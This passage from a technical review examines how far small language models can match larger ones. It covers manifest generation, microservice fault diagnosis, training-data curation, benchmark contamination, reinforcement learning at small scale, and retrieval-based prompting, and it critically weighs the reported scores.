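| 1,200 | strict | 768 tokens | 91.5% |

Doubling the training set did not raise the score. It fell by 3.5 points, which could easily be chance on 200 files. The third row uses the same trained model as the first, but with a higher output limit and a stricter prompt that forbade any text outside the file. Together, these changes raised its score by 9 points, about 2.7 standard errors.

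Kozachok and colleagues credit the strict output format for most of the gain, but they changed the prompt and the output limit together. A long manifest cut off at 512 tokens is incomplete whatever the prompt, so some of the gain may come from the higher limit. They also did not run the model with 2,000 examples under the strict settings.

The errors suggest that format was the main problem. In the run with 2,000 examples, 43 files failed: 21 had invalid syntax, 14 broke the schema and 8 had parts that did not match. In the best run, most of the remaining errors were schema errors, such as a field in the wrong part of the file. Avoiding these requires knowledge of Kubernetes, which a stricter prompt does not supply.

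The 91.5% pass rate overstates the files' usefulness because none of the four checks compares a file with the request. A manifest with two copies still passes if the user asked for three. The test requests also came from the same generator as the training data, and the researchers never submitted the files to a Kubernetes server. The study shows that 1.5B parameters can be enough for valid files of this kind, but it cannot locate a threshold because it covers only one model size and has no score for the untrained model.

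### Finding the cause of a fault

An online shop may consist of dozens of small programs (microservices) that call one another. If the shipping service slows down, the checkout page waits for it and slows down too, and an engineer sees alarms from both. Root-cause analysis means finding out which component failed first.

In *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, Lee, Park and colleagues at Hanyang University (2026) tested small models on this task using records of faults in several systems. The model receives log messages, records of calls between services, a map of which components depend on which, and measurements such as memory use. Depending on the question, it must name the component that failed, the type of fault, the time the fault began (to within a minute), or a combination of these. A diagnosis counts as exact only if every requested element is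 right.

The usual input for fault diagnosis was poor. Existing systems pick out measurements that differ sharply from those of the previous few minutes. With this input, three models of 4B to 20B parameters got fewer than 4% of diagnoses exactly right. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got only about 10.5%, so size was not the main obstacle.

In data from a bank, one program's memory use normally rises and falls every five minutes, and the usual method flagged it in 97% of the periods without a fault. The failed component was among the listed candidates in 99% of incidents but had the largest anomaly score in only 8%.

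The researchers therefore counted how often each signal raises a false alarm. They wrote this frequency next to the signal in the prompt and listed the components with the rarest false alarms first. In the bank data, this put the failed component at the top of the list in two-thirds of incidents.

Qwen3 4B still made poor use of the evidence. In 640 attempts with the old input, it always examined several components and how a fault might have spread, but in 76% of attempts it justified its answer by citing a large anomaly score, and in 68% the answer contradicted its own written analysis. Adding a worked example to the prompt raised the share of correct first answers from 16% to 56% when the example had the same cause. With the component names hidden, the share was only 21%, so the model had mostly copied the name.

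The training aimed at the point where the reasoning turns into an answer:

1. The model answers each training incident many times, and the researchers cut its written reasoning at 30%, 45% and 60% of its length. They discard cuts where the answer is already settled.
2. From each remaining cut, the model continues 16 times. Where some continuations reach the right answer and others do not, the researchers pair a right one with a wrong one.
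3. If no continuation is right, they add a hint about the answer to the prompt, collect a correct continuation and remove the hint before training.
4. They also pair partly correct answers, preferring the one with more elements right.
5. Direct preference optimisation, a training method that works on such pairs, makes the better continuation more probable and the worse one less probable.

Another model, Claude Opus 5, checked the preferred continuations for claims the input did not support. The table gives the share of exact diagnoses, averaged over three sets of incidents. All models received the improved input.

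| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B | lower than after | 19–20% |
| Qwen3 4B | 20% | 33% |
| Qwen3 14B | 26% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18% | 30% |

Qwen3 4B averaged about 4% with the old input. The improved input added roughly 16 points, and training added another 13. The trained 4B model beat the untrained 14B model and nearly matched the trained 14B model. Storing the 4B model's weights in 4 bits lowered its score by only 2 points and cut the time per incident from 44 to 20 seconds.

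Even at the best of these scores, two in three diagnoses contain an error. Accuracy also fell on unfamiliar systems. A 4B model trained only on the bank's incidents got 10.7% and 6.4% of diagnoses exactly right on two sets from an internet provider, though a competing 14B model did worse on both.

### Wrong form and wrong diagnosis

A program can detect a badly formatted answer without knowing the right one, so developers can block it, reject it or ask the model to try again. This is why filters and strict prompts worked so well on tool calls and manifests. These checks don't catch a wrong diagnosis written in valid JSON. In the Hanyang study, training reduced wrong diagnoses at every model size, but the 0.6B and 1.7B models still made them about as often after training as the 4B model did before it.

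The evidence that diagnosis needs about 4B parameters is much weaker than the table suggests. The size comparison uses only 137 test incidents, and the 95% margin of error on the trained 4B model's score is up to about 9 points. That model's 13-point lead over the trained 1.7B model is probably real, but its 7-point lead over the untrained 14B model is less certain.

All-or-nothing scoring may also have made the improvement between 1.7B and 4B look more abrupt. If a correct answer must identify the component, fault type and time, and errors are independent, raising the accuracy on each element from 58% to 69% raises exact diagnoses from 20% to 33%. Lee and colleagues do not give partial scores by model size, so it is impossible to tell how gradual the improvement was.

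There is also no Qwen3 model between 1.7B and 4B, and the 1.7B model may be unusual. Masri, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Small Language Models and Small Reasoning Language Models*, asked models to rate the severity of Linux log messages with a single digit and included five similar messages with known ratings in the prompt. Qwen3 0.6B got 88% right, the 1.7B model 29% and the 4B model 96%. The 0.6B score rules out the size threshold that the other two scores would suggest on their own. Some low scores in that study were again caused by answers in the wrong format. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, for example, scored 0% because it wrote long explanations instead of a digit.

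The Gemma result supports the training method in a second family, but it covers only one model size, so it can't show whether there is a threshold. The method may itself put small models at a disadvantage, because the training pairs consist of each model's own answers. A model that rarely reasons to the right cause has fewer good examples to learn from, and the hints may not make up for this.

Training with worked solutions from larger models has in fact taken a 1.5B model much further on another diagnostic task. Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks*, gave models simulated measurements from a car driving through a mobile network and a list of eight possible causes for a slow connection. Two 32B models wrote step-by-step diagnoses, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on the correct ones,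 then applied reinforcement learning. Scores are the percentage of correct answers in one attempt:

| Model | Before training | After training | After training, on a reshuffled test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.3 | 87.6 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18.9 | 95.9 | 93.2 |

Chance level is 12.5%, so the 1.5B and 7B models were guessing before training. After training, they performed about equally well, with no sign of a threshold between them. Fine-tuning alone and reinforcement learning alone each left the 1.5B model at about 20%. Elsewhere, the paper gives a lower figure of 80.4% for the two combined, but that is still far above 20%.

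The 5G task is easier than diagnosing a fault among microservices. The prompt lists every possible cause and gives a limit to check for several of them, such as a car travelling faster than 40 km/h or an antenna more than 1 km away. In one microservice incident, the model had to identify which of 28 components had failed, and the type and time of the fault. The 4B figure therefore applies to one kind of diagnosis, one model family and one way of training.

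## Small models that beat larger ones: the part played by training data

Training on worked solutions from larger models let a 1.5B Qwen model diagnose 5G faults as well as a 7B model trained the same way. Developers of general-purpose small models claim more broadly that better training data lets their models beat much larger ones on many tasks. This claim holds up fairly well for maths, code and tool use, but poorly for factual knowledge. Many reported wins are also partly due to the choice of tests and comparison models.

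### Phi and the synthetic textbook

Microsoft's Phi models popularised the idea that carefully chosen training data can help small models beat larger ones. Phi-1, a 1.3B-parameter model for Python code from 2023, learned from only about 7 billion tokens of filtered code and GPT-3.5-written textbook passages and exercises. By late 2024 the series had reached 14B parameters, and its training data still included a large share of synthetic text. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, count Phi-1, Phi-3 mini and early versions of Phi-4 among the small models that approached or beat much larger ones on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of Python problems.

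Phi-3 mini, with 3.8B parameters, also shows the weakness of this approach. In Microsoft's own tests, it solved 82.5% of the GSM8K problems, while Mistral 7B solved 46.4%. But on Bojie Li's test of rare facts, Phi-3 mini scored 28.9% and Mistral 7B scored 37.6%. By Li's fitted line, Phi-3 mini recalls about as much as a typical 2B model. One likely reason is that textbooks explain the same methods many times but mention few obscure facts.

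### Nanbeige4-3B: filtering the text and ordering it

When a small model beats a larger one, the advantage may come from pre-training or from fine-tuning. The *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025), by a lab at the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, includes an experiment that separates their effects.

The lab first had a strong model label a sample of its text for qualities such as fluency and density of reasoning. It then trained a smaller model to reproduce the labels and used it to label the rest. The lab considered more than 60 qualities and kept 20. Scores from 0 to 9 selected better data than yes-or-no labels, and labels about content predicted quality better than labels about format. The lab also searched for text that resembled a set of trusted documents. These steps discarded tens of trillions of tokens and kept 12.5 trillion. The lab trained its model on all of these at least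 once and on the best 6.5 trillion at least twice, for a total of 23 trillion. About 15% of the total was synthetic, including question-and-answer pairs, lecture notes and long worked solutions.

Most developers shuffle their data. Nanbeige put the best text late, in this order:

1. The first 12.5 trillion tokens covered the whole filtered collection.
2. The next 6.5 trillion came only from the best part.
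3. During the last 4 trillion, the lab gradually reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each batch shifts the weights.

To test the ordering, the lab trained two 1B models on the same tokens. For one, it shuffled the good and medium text together, and for the other, it saved a second pass of the good text for later. Ordering raised the score on GSM8K from 27.1% to 34.3% and on a Chinese maths test from 34.5% to 39.5%, but on MMLU only from 49.2% to 50.6%. The lab attributes the smaller gain on MMLU to its filter favouring text dense in reasoning over text dense in knowledge. Because the lab trained only one model of each kind, some of the smaller differences could be luck.

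The lab then fine-tuned its base model and two Qwen3 base models on the same 500,000 examples with the same settings, and repeated this with three public datasets. The table gives percentage scores on three of the six tests. AIME is an American school maths competition with 30 problems a year, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Instruction data | Test | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Nanbeige4-3B |
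|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | AIME 2024 | 24.6 | 37.9 | 52.9 |
| Nemotron | GPQA | 44.6 | 48.9 | 53.4 |
| Nemotron | LiveCodeBench v5 | 15.9 | 27.6 | 35.9 |
| Ring-Lite | AIME 2024 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| Ring-Lite | GPQA | 51.4 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Ring-Lite | LiveCodeBench v5 | 20.7 | 30.2 | 33.3 |
| OpenThoughts3 | AIME 2024 | 52.9 | 60.4 | 62.4 |
| OpenThoughts3 | GPQA | 49.6 | 55.3 | 56.9 |
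| OpenThoughts3 | LiveCodeBench v5 | 27.2 | 35.2 | 40.9 |

Nanbeige4-3B beat Qwen3 8B in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Because the fine-tuning was identical, the lead must come from the base model, and the most likely cause is the filtering and ordering of its training data. The size of the lead depends on the instruction data, though. On AIME 2024 it was 15 points with the Nemotron data but only 2 points, less than one problem out of 30, with OpenThoughts3. Switching from Nemotron to OpenThoughts3 raised Qwen3 8B's score by 22.5 points, more than switching to the Nanbeige base model would have. Good fine-tuning data can therefore replace some of what good pre-training supplies. Nanbeige's pre-training text already contained long worked solutions, so the model may have had less to learn from them during fine-tuning.

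The name also understates the model's size. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists its successor, Nanbeige4.1-3B, at 3.9B parameters. If the first version is the same size, it is about as large as Qwen3 4B and roughly half the size of Qwen3 8B.

### MobileLLM-R1: choosing data by its influence

Nanbeige does not publish its data. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MobileLLM-R1*, worked at Meta with open datasets only, and built models of 140M, 360M and 950M parameters. They had to decide how much of each dataset to use. The obvious method is to try many mixtures and keep the one with the best benchmark scores, but that is expensive and fits the mixture to the benchmarks. They used the datasets themselves as the yardstick:

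1. From each dataset they picked about 10,000 of the most educational and reasoning-heavy examples, and grouped these into three probe sets, for code, maths and general knowledge.
2. For a sample of training examples from each dataset, they estimated the influence on each probe set, meaning how much training on the example would lower the loss there. The estimate compares the directions in which the two texts would shift the weights.
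3. They added up the influence over the three probe sets and over ten stages of training, giving later stages more weight.
4. Each dataset's share of the training tokens was its average influence per token, divided by the sum of these averages.

If three datasets had average influences of 3, 2 and 1, they would supply a half, a third and a sixth of the tokens. An example from a code dataset gets credit for improving maths as well as code. This matters because, when the researchers left out one dataset at a time, they found that a code collection helped maths more than a maths collection helped code. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a large set of educational web pages, hurt performance most in all three areas. Wikipedia did little for maths or code.

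After pre-training, the researchers ran two shorter rounds of 100 billion tokens each, in which they used the model itself to recompute the influences and dropped every example that no longer helped. In total, the models trained on 4.2 trillion tokens, about 2 trillion of them distinct. That total is less than other small models receive (Qwen3 used 36 trillion), but it is still about 4,400 tokens for each parameter of the 950M model, more than 200 times the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues found best for a fixed training budget.

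The headline result is a score of 15.5 on AIME for the 950M model, compared with 0.6 for the 1.48B OLMo 2 and 0.3 for SmolLM2 1.7B. Neither rival had comparable training in long written reasoning, so this says little about pre-training. The researchers therefore also fine-tuned all the models on the same reasoning data, and the gap shrank:

| Model | Parameters | MATH | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench v6 |
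|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 135M | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| MobileLLM-R1 140M | 140M | 4.8 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 362M | 5.2 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| MobileLLM-R1 360M | 359M | 19.2 | 23.8 | 4.0 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.71B | 41.4 | 50.5 | 7.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1.48B | 53.0 | 58.8 | 11.4 |
| MobileLLM-R1 950M | 949M | 57.8 | 68.5 | 13.7 |

The 950M model still scores 5 to 18 points higher on the maths tests than two models that are 56% and 80% larger. This is a fairer measure of what the data mixture achieved than the AIME scores. Zhao, Chang and colleagues also report that it matches or surpasses Qwen3 0.6B on several reasoning tests after training on about an eighth as much text, but their model is more than 50% larger than Qwen3 0.6B.

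Size still matters a great deal in this table. With the same recipe and fine-tuning, the 950M model solves about three times as many MATH problems as the 360M one. At 140M, the better mixture gains at most two points on any test, and long reasoning may even lower scores. The 140M model solved 16.3% of GSM8K before fine-tuning and 3.7% after, although the prompts may have differed.

### MiniCPM5-2B and its scores

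The strongest recent claim for a model of this size is for MiniCPM5-2B, which the Chinese open-source group OpenBMB released on 7 September 2026. It has 2.52B parameters, or 1.98B without the embedding table. OpenBMB's Hugging Face page for the model, *MiniCPM5 2B*, reports an average score of 53.9 over 34 tests, compared with 51.1 for Qwen3.5 4B, the best of the larger models listed.

OpenBMB used an unusually large amount of fine-tuning data, 400 billion tokens of worked reasoning, or about 160 per parameter. It then trained 16 expert models with reinforcement learning, each on one kind of task such as maths, code or writing, and distilled them into a single model. Reinforcement learning and distillation together raised scores by 11 points on average on reasoning and general tests and by 7 points on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps.

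Artificial Analysis (2026) independently tested MiniCPM5-2B for its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of about ten tests. The same model scores 23 on version 4.1.1 of the index and 15 on version 4.2, which Artificial Analysis introduced three days before the model's release. Version 4.2 removed GPQA Diamond, on which the best models were already close to the maximum score and MiniCPM5-2B scores 70%. It added GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, where MiniCPM5-2B passes 1% of the tasks. If both tests had a weight of 10%, which is GDP.pdf's weight in the next version, this change alone would account for about 7 of the 8 points lost. Version 4.2 also added a test on office projects and gave more weight to tests with private questions.

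The 53.9 on OpenBMB's page is a different measure, a plain average of 34 tests that the developer chose. Several of them leave this model little room to improve. For example, it scores 97% on one telecoms customer-service test.

MiniCPM5-2B scores 15 points on version 4.2, level with Qwen3.5 9B, whose score is an estimate, and four points ahead of Granite 4.2 3B, the next-best open model under 4B. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 12B vs. MiMo-V2.5-Pro* gives Gemma 4 12B a similar score of 14, but on version 4.3.2. That version has harder programming tasks and another new agent test, so this comparison is less exact.

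### Specialists: relation extraction and a rare programming language

A small model can also beat larger ones on a single task it has been trained for. Christou and Tsoumakas fine-tuned five models of 360M to 3B parameters for relation extraction, which turns text into labelled facts. From "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", for example, the model should extract the pair Marie Curie and Warsaw with the label "place of birth". They fine-tuned each model in six ways and tested them on nine public datasets using F1, which combines the share of extracted relations that are right with the share of true relations that the model finds.

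The paper's best model under 1B parameters, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 0.5B, averaged 0.83 on general text. With a short prompt and no worked examples, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.66. On a set of biographies with human labels, the best fine-tuned model scored 0.92 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.83. The lead was largest on a set of fiction that GPT-4o had labelled.

The 0.5B model's lead over GPT-5.4 comes from its training examples. Christou and Tsoumakas themselves caution that this lead does not show that the smaller model understands text better. Each dataset has its own conventions, for instance on whether a sentence about where somebody lives also counts as evidence of where they were born. The fine-tuned models had learned these conventions from labelled examples, while the large models had to guess them. RoBERTa, a much older model that can only sort text into fixed classes,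 also beat both large models after training on the same task. Size contributed little, since the larger model was only slightly better in the cleanest comparison within one family.

Kier, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to complete code in Pharo, a programming language with about 2,000 public code repositories, compared with some 26 million for Python. They collected 387,159 short pieces of Pharo code and used the low-rank method to train Qwen2.5 Coder models of four sizes, along with a 4B model from another family. In the test, they removed part of a correct program, had the model fill the gap and ran the program's tests. One version of the test removes a complete unit of syntax. The other starts at a random point and removes everything up to the end of the statement, which is closer to how programmers ask for help. These are the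 shares of gaps filled correctly on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval that the researchers translated into Pharo:

| Model | Complete unit, before training | Complete unit, after | Random start, before | Random start, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 0.5B | 32.5% | 62.2% | 18.1% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 1.5B | 29.8% | 78.7% | 12.0% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 71.5% | 83.7% | 44.5% | 51.8% |
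| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 71.1% | 89.0% | 45.2% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 92.0% | | 45.1% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.1% | | 51.5% | |

Before training, the four Qwen2.5 models seem to show a clear capability threshold, with the score on complete units jumping by 42 points between 1.5B and 3B. After training, the same step adds 5 points, and scores climb steadily from 62% to 89% across the four models. The model sizes stayed the same, so the jump must have reflected something that a few hundred thousand examples could teach. Most failures of the untrained models were syntax errors, which suggests that the 1.5B model had not learned to write valid Pharo.

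The fine-tuned 3B and 7B models beat the 480B model at random starting points and roughly tie with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On complete units, both large models stay ahead. The test may partly favour the small models, because their fine-tuning examples used the same rule for where a gap ends. They had therefore practised stopping in the right place, while the large models had to work it out. The result is still useful to a Pharo programmer, because the 7B model takes 4.3 GB at 4 bits per weight and runs on a recent laptop. The result doesn't show how well the model would write a whole program or handle another language.

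### Other explanations for a win

A model may have seen the test questions during training, which is called contamination. Public benchmarks are on the web, and synthetic exercises can imitate them closely. Developers usually search the training text for long matches with test questions. Yin Li (2026; not the Li who wrote the rare-facts test) checked a 135M model's training data in *L20-Edu-135M*, looking for runs of 13 matching tokens and rejecting examples that overlapped a test question by at least 60%. The check removed 23 examples and kept almost 3 million. It would probably miss a reworded or translated question, and Li does not claim that it proves the data clean.

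Contamination can also show in the scores, because a contaminated model does unusually well on the older of two similar tests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar test for frontier models, which compares benchmarks to detect scores that rise after a benchmark's release. The scores on OpenBMB's page can be used for a crude version of this test. The eight rival models scored 5.4 points higher on average on the AIME problems of 2026 than on those of 2025, but MiniCPM5-2B scored 86.5% on both. Familiarity with the 2025 problems would produce this pattern, but so would chance, since 5.4 points is fewer than two problems out of 30. A model near the top of the scale also has less room to improve.

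Private questions give better protection against memorisation. Artificial Analysis doubled the share of tests with private questions or answers in its Intelligence Index to 40% in version 4.2, then raised it to 45% in version 4.3. On the private office-project test, MiniCPM5-2B had a rating of 438, above the 324 of Granite 4.2 8B, a model three times its size. MiniCPM5-2B's skill at agent tasks is therefore unlikely to come from memorised questions.

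Nanbeige distilled its final model from its larger one, Nanbeige3.5-Pro, by training it to imitate the larger model's best answers and match its probabilities for each token. This step alone raised scores by about 8% on AIME, 10% on GPQA and 30% on a tool-use test, in relative terms. Users do get these abilities in a small model, but its win over larger rivals is partly due to Nanbeige3.5-Pro and doesn't show that good web text alone would have been enough. The rivals' developers could also distil their own models, so a lead of this kind may not last.

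The choice of tests matters too. eWeek's *MiniCPM5-2B Tops Larger AI Models in OpenBMB Tests* (2026) pointed out that MiniCPM5-2B beat Qwen3.5 4B on 20 of the 34 tests and lost the other 14. OpenBMB ran 27 of the 34 tests for its model and most of those for its rivals, and some rivals may not have run as intended. On IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as a word limit, two Gemma models scored 31% and 44%, while every other model listed scored at least 77%. A fault in how OpenBMB ran the Gemma models would explain these low scores better than a lack of ability.

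Many wins are also over older rivals. The Nanbeige report compares the finished 3B model, from November 2025, with Qwen3 models of several sizes, and stresses that it beats Qwen3 32B. These are some of the scores:

| Test | Qwen3 4B (July 2025) | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B (April 2025) | Nanbeige4-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 81.3 | 67.3 | 70.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.2 | 62.0 | 64.0 | 68.7 | 82.2 |
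| SuperGPQA (285 graduate subjects) | 46.7 | 39.1 | 46.8 | 54.1 | 53.2 |
| FullStack Bench (programming) | 47.1 | 51.5 | 55.7 | 58.2 | 48.0 |

Alibaba's updated 4B model beats its 32B model by 8 points on AIME because it is three months newer, so beating the 32B model on this test is not very impressive. The updated 4B model is a more informative comparison. Nanbeige4-3B leads it by 4 points on AIME, 15 on GPQA Diamond and less than a point on FullStack Bench, where the 8B, 14B and 32B models all beat both.

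Leads over models of similar size also disappear fast. Artificial Analysis later ranked small open models on a new scale, its Progress Index. Its *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* lists K2 Horizon 3.7B at 242 points, MiniCPM5-2B at 221, LFM3-1.7B at 216 and Nanbeige4.1-3B at 180. LFM3-1.7B scores nearly as high as MiniCPM5-2B with about a third fewer parameters.

### Reinforcement learning with almost nothing to reward

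Nanbeige4-3B and MiniCPM5-2B were both trained partly with reinforcement learning, but Yin Li's 135M model shows that the method does not work equally well at every size. Li trained the model from scratch at the University of Birmingham on one graphics card, with 13 billion tokens, about 100 per parameter. It averaged 41.5% over six standard tests, compared with 49.2% for SmolLM2 135M, which was trained on about 150 times as much text, and 39.5% for the smallest GPT-2.

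Li then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K, with a reward for each correct final answer. The model solved 24 of the 1,319 test problems before this training and 21 afterwards, or 16 when it could write longer answers. These differences could be due to chance, so the safest reading is that the training did not help.

The probable reason is that the model had few successes to learn from. The method Li used compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more probable. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that problem. With a success rate of 1.8% and, say, eight attempts per problem, the model would solve about 14% of problems at least once. The real share would be lower if its successes were concentrated on the same easy problems. Li treats this explanation as a hypothesis. With longer answers, a quarter of the replies contained no readable result,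 so other things also went wrong.

Nanbeige avoided the difficulty by filtering problems before each stage of reinforcement learning. The lab had the model try every problem 16 times and kept only those it solved 10% to 90% of the time. A 135M model that solves 2% of GSM8K would have few problems left after this filtering. The 1.5B model that Sana and colleagues trained on 5G faults likewise needed worked solutions before reinforcement learning helped much.

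Better pre-training data might also supply the first successes that reinforcement learning needs. In the tests by Zhao, Chang and colleagues, SmolLM2 135M solved 1.8% of GSM8K as a base model, no more than Li's model, despite being trained on 2 trillion tokens. MobileLLM-R1 140M, trained on about twice as many tokens in a different mixture, solved 16.3%. A model of about the same size can therefore have about nine times as many successes to reward. Nobody has yet published a test of whether reinforcement learning would then work at 140M.

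### The abilities that move to smaller sizes

Sorting OpenBMB's 34 tests by the kind of ability they measure makes the pattern clearer. These are average scores for MiniCPM5-2B and for Qwen3.5 4B, which is nearly twice its size:

| Kind of test | Number of tests | MiniCPM5-2B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 5 | 42.7 | 32.5 |
| Tool use | 3 | 61.5 | 51.9 |
| General agent tasks | 4 | 36.4 | 29.4 |
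| Web search | 3 | 57.3 | 50.5 |
| Maths | 4 | 82.9 | 81.1 |
| Long texts | 4 | 53.9 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 3 | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Software work in a code base or terminal | 3 | 23.1 | 29.2 |
| General knowledge | 5 | 55.1 | 61.3 |

The smaller model scored lower on all five knowledge tests, trailing by 12 points on SuperGPQA. This agrees with the flat trend in factual recall that Bojie Li found for models of a fixed size. On Artificial Analysis's private test of factual knowledge, the smaller model answered 8% of the questions correctly, half as many as Qwen3.5 9B. But its overall score was better, −12 against −53, because it attempted only 29% of the questions and wrong answers lose points.

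Maths and code training can even reduce a very small model's knowledge. The 950M model from Zhao, Chang and colleagues scored 45.6% on MMLU after fine-tuning on science problems, but 40.4% after fine-tuning on maths and code problems instead.

In programming, competition maths and tool calling, a limited set of methods solves many questions, so a developer can produce millions of worked examples and check the answers automatically. For narrow tasks such as relation extraction and Pharo completion, a few hundred thousand examples cover most of the inputs a model will receive. In all of these areas, better data has reduced the model size needed for a given score, often by half or more.

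Results on longer software tasks are mixed. MiniCPM5-2B fixed 46% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software, compared with 34% for Qwen3.5 4B. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the 4B model led by 28% to 14%. On a test of command-line work, MiniCPM5-2B scored 9%, compared with 26% for the 4B model and 29% for Qwen3.5 9B. Developers may well close these gaps with more training on such tasks, as they did for shorter programming problems, but by September 2026 OpenBMB had not, even with half a million agent examples.

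## Supplying what a small model lacks: retrieved text, instructions and tools

Better training data has done little to help small models recall rare facts, because each fact takes up its own space in the weights. A user can instead put the missing knowledge in the prompt. A retrieval program searches a collection of documents for text related to the question and adds the best matches to the prompt. A model can also call a search tool itself. The number of parameters this help replaces depends on the kind of text the model receives and whether the model can use it.

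### Instructions instead of passages

A passage from a medical textbook supplies facts, but the model still has to work out how they apply to the patient in the question. Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran (2025), in *Big Reasoning with Small Models*, had GPT-5 do that work in advance and store the result as instructions, each for one type of problem:

1. An embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, processed the training questions of an exam. The researchers grouped questions whose lists were close together.
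2. GPT-5 read up to five questions from each group and wrote an instruction in two parts: background knowledge, and steps for solving such a problem.
3. For each new question, the embedding model found the five closest groups, and a program put their instructions into the prompt.

One instruction for severe ulcerative colitis, for example, lists the tests that could perforate the bowel and puts a plain abdominal x-ray before any other scan. A test question describes a feverish woman with this disease and a rigid, swollen abdomen, and asks for the next step. With the instruction in its prompt, Qwen 3.5 2B correctly chose the x-ray over a CT scan and a colonoscopy.

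The store held 8,414 instructions for MedQA (the US medical licensing questions), 1,048 for the law questions in MMLU and 29,093 for MathQA, a set of maths word problems. Instructions of about 500 tokens generally worked better than ones two or three times as long. The original version of the study tested 13 models without any further training. These are the results for ten of them:

| Model | MedQA alone | MedQA with instructions | Change in law | Change in maths |
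|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 30% | 19% | −11 points | −3 points |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 21% | 31% | −1 | +10 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 45% | 60% | +1 | +1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 36% | 32% | −2 | −2 |
| Llama 3 3B | 49% | 50% | +5 | +4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 64% | 73% | +11 | +1 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 34% | 47% | −1 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 44% | +16 | +14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 54% | +14 | +10 |
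| Qwen3 14B | 73% | 83% | +12 | +12 |

Alkiek and colleagues report that instructions raise scores by an average of 9.4 points in medicine, 7.9 in law and 5.1 in maths, and conclude that instructions help reliably from about 3B parameters. These averages match those for the nine models with 3B parameters or more, so they exclude the smaller models whose scores fell.

The 3B limit does not hold across families. Llama goes from a loss at 1B to a small gain at 3B, and Gemma 2 from a loss at 2B to a large gain at 9B, but Qwen3 already gains 15 points on MedQA at 1.7B. Some of the gains may come from poor starting scores. Mistral 7B got 22% of the law questions right on its own, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so instructions may have helped partly by getting it to give a readable answer.

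A later version of the study used five newer models and compared the instructions with ordinary passages. These are the MedQA scores, in percent:

| Model | Alone | With five passages | With five instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 51.8 | 58.5 | 67.6 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 57.2 | 62.0 | 69.4 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 62.5 | 67.2 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 71.2 | 73.6 | 80.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 78.7 | 79.3 | 84.0 |

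Passages added 3.9 points on average, and instructions added 10.6. Qwen 3.5 2B gained the most, which is further evidence against a 3B limit. The average gains in law and maths were only 3.3 and 2.4 points, and Qwen 3.5 2B gained nothing in law.

The instructions beat the passages mainly because they contained the needed fact more often. GPT-5, as judge, found it in the instructions for 982 of the 1,273 questions and in the passages for 821. When both contained the fact, instructions corrected 65% of the wrong answers and passages 58%, a much smaller difference. In all four models tested, the background part of an instruction also corrected more wrong medical answers than the steps did. This may be why instructions help less in maths, where the models have already learned most of the methods.

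The method needs many solved questions similar to the ones users will ask, which here came from the training half of the same exam. No instruction shared a run of 13 words with a test question, so copying is unlikely. A company without thousands of past questions would probably gain less.

### A larger model's reasoning as reference text

*Automated MCQA Benchmarking at Scale* (Gokdemir, Getty et al., 2025) compared source text with reasoning traces, the written-out reasoning of a larger model. The researchers split about 22,500 papers and abstracts on radiation and cancer biology into passages and had GPT-4.1 write a seven-option question about each passage. After filtering, 16,680 questions remained. GPT-4.1 then answered these, and the researchers stored its reasoning in three styles, with the final answers removed.

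Eight models answered the questions alone, with retrieved passages and with retrieved traces. They also took a real exam for radiation specialists, with 335 usable questions. The table gives accuracy in percent, using the best of the three trace styles for each model:

| Model | Generated questions: alone | Passages | Traces | Real exam: alone | Passages | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 17.6 | 43.4 | 71.0 | 8.9 | 26.3 | 31.9 |
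| SmolLM3 3B | 47.1 | 80.3 | 85.6 | 37.7 | 70.6 | 77.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 74.5 | 83.7 | 87.8 | 48.4 | 55.1 | 60.5 |
| OLMo 7B | 38.0 | 44.3 | 73.6 | 44.6 | 26.9 | 56.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.7 | 83.9 | 88.9 | 49.4 | 54.2 | 57.5 |
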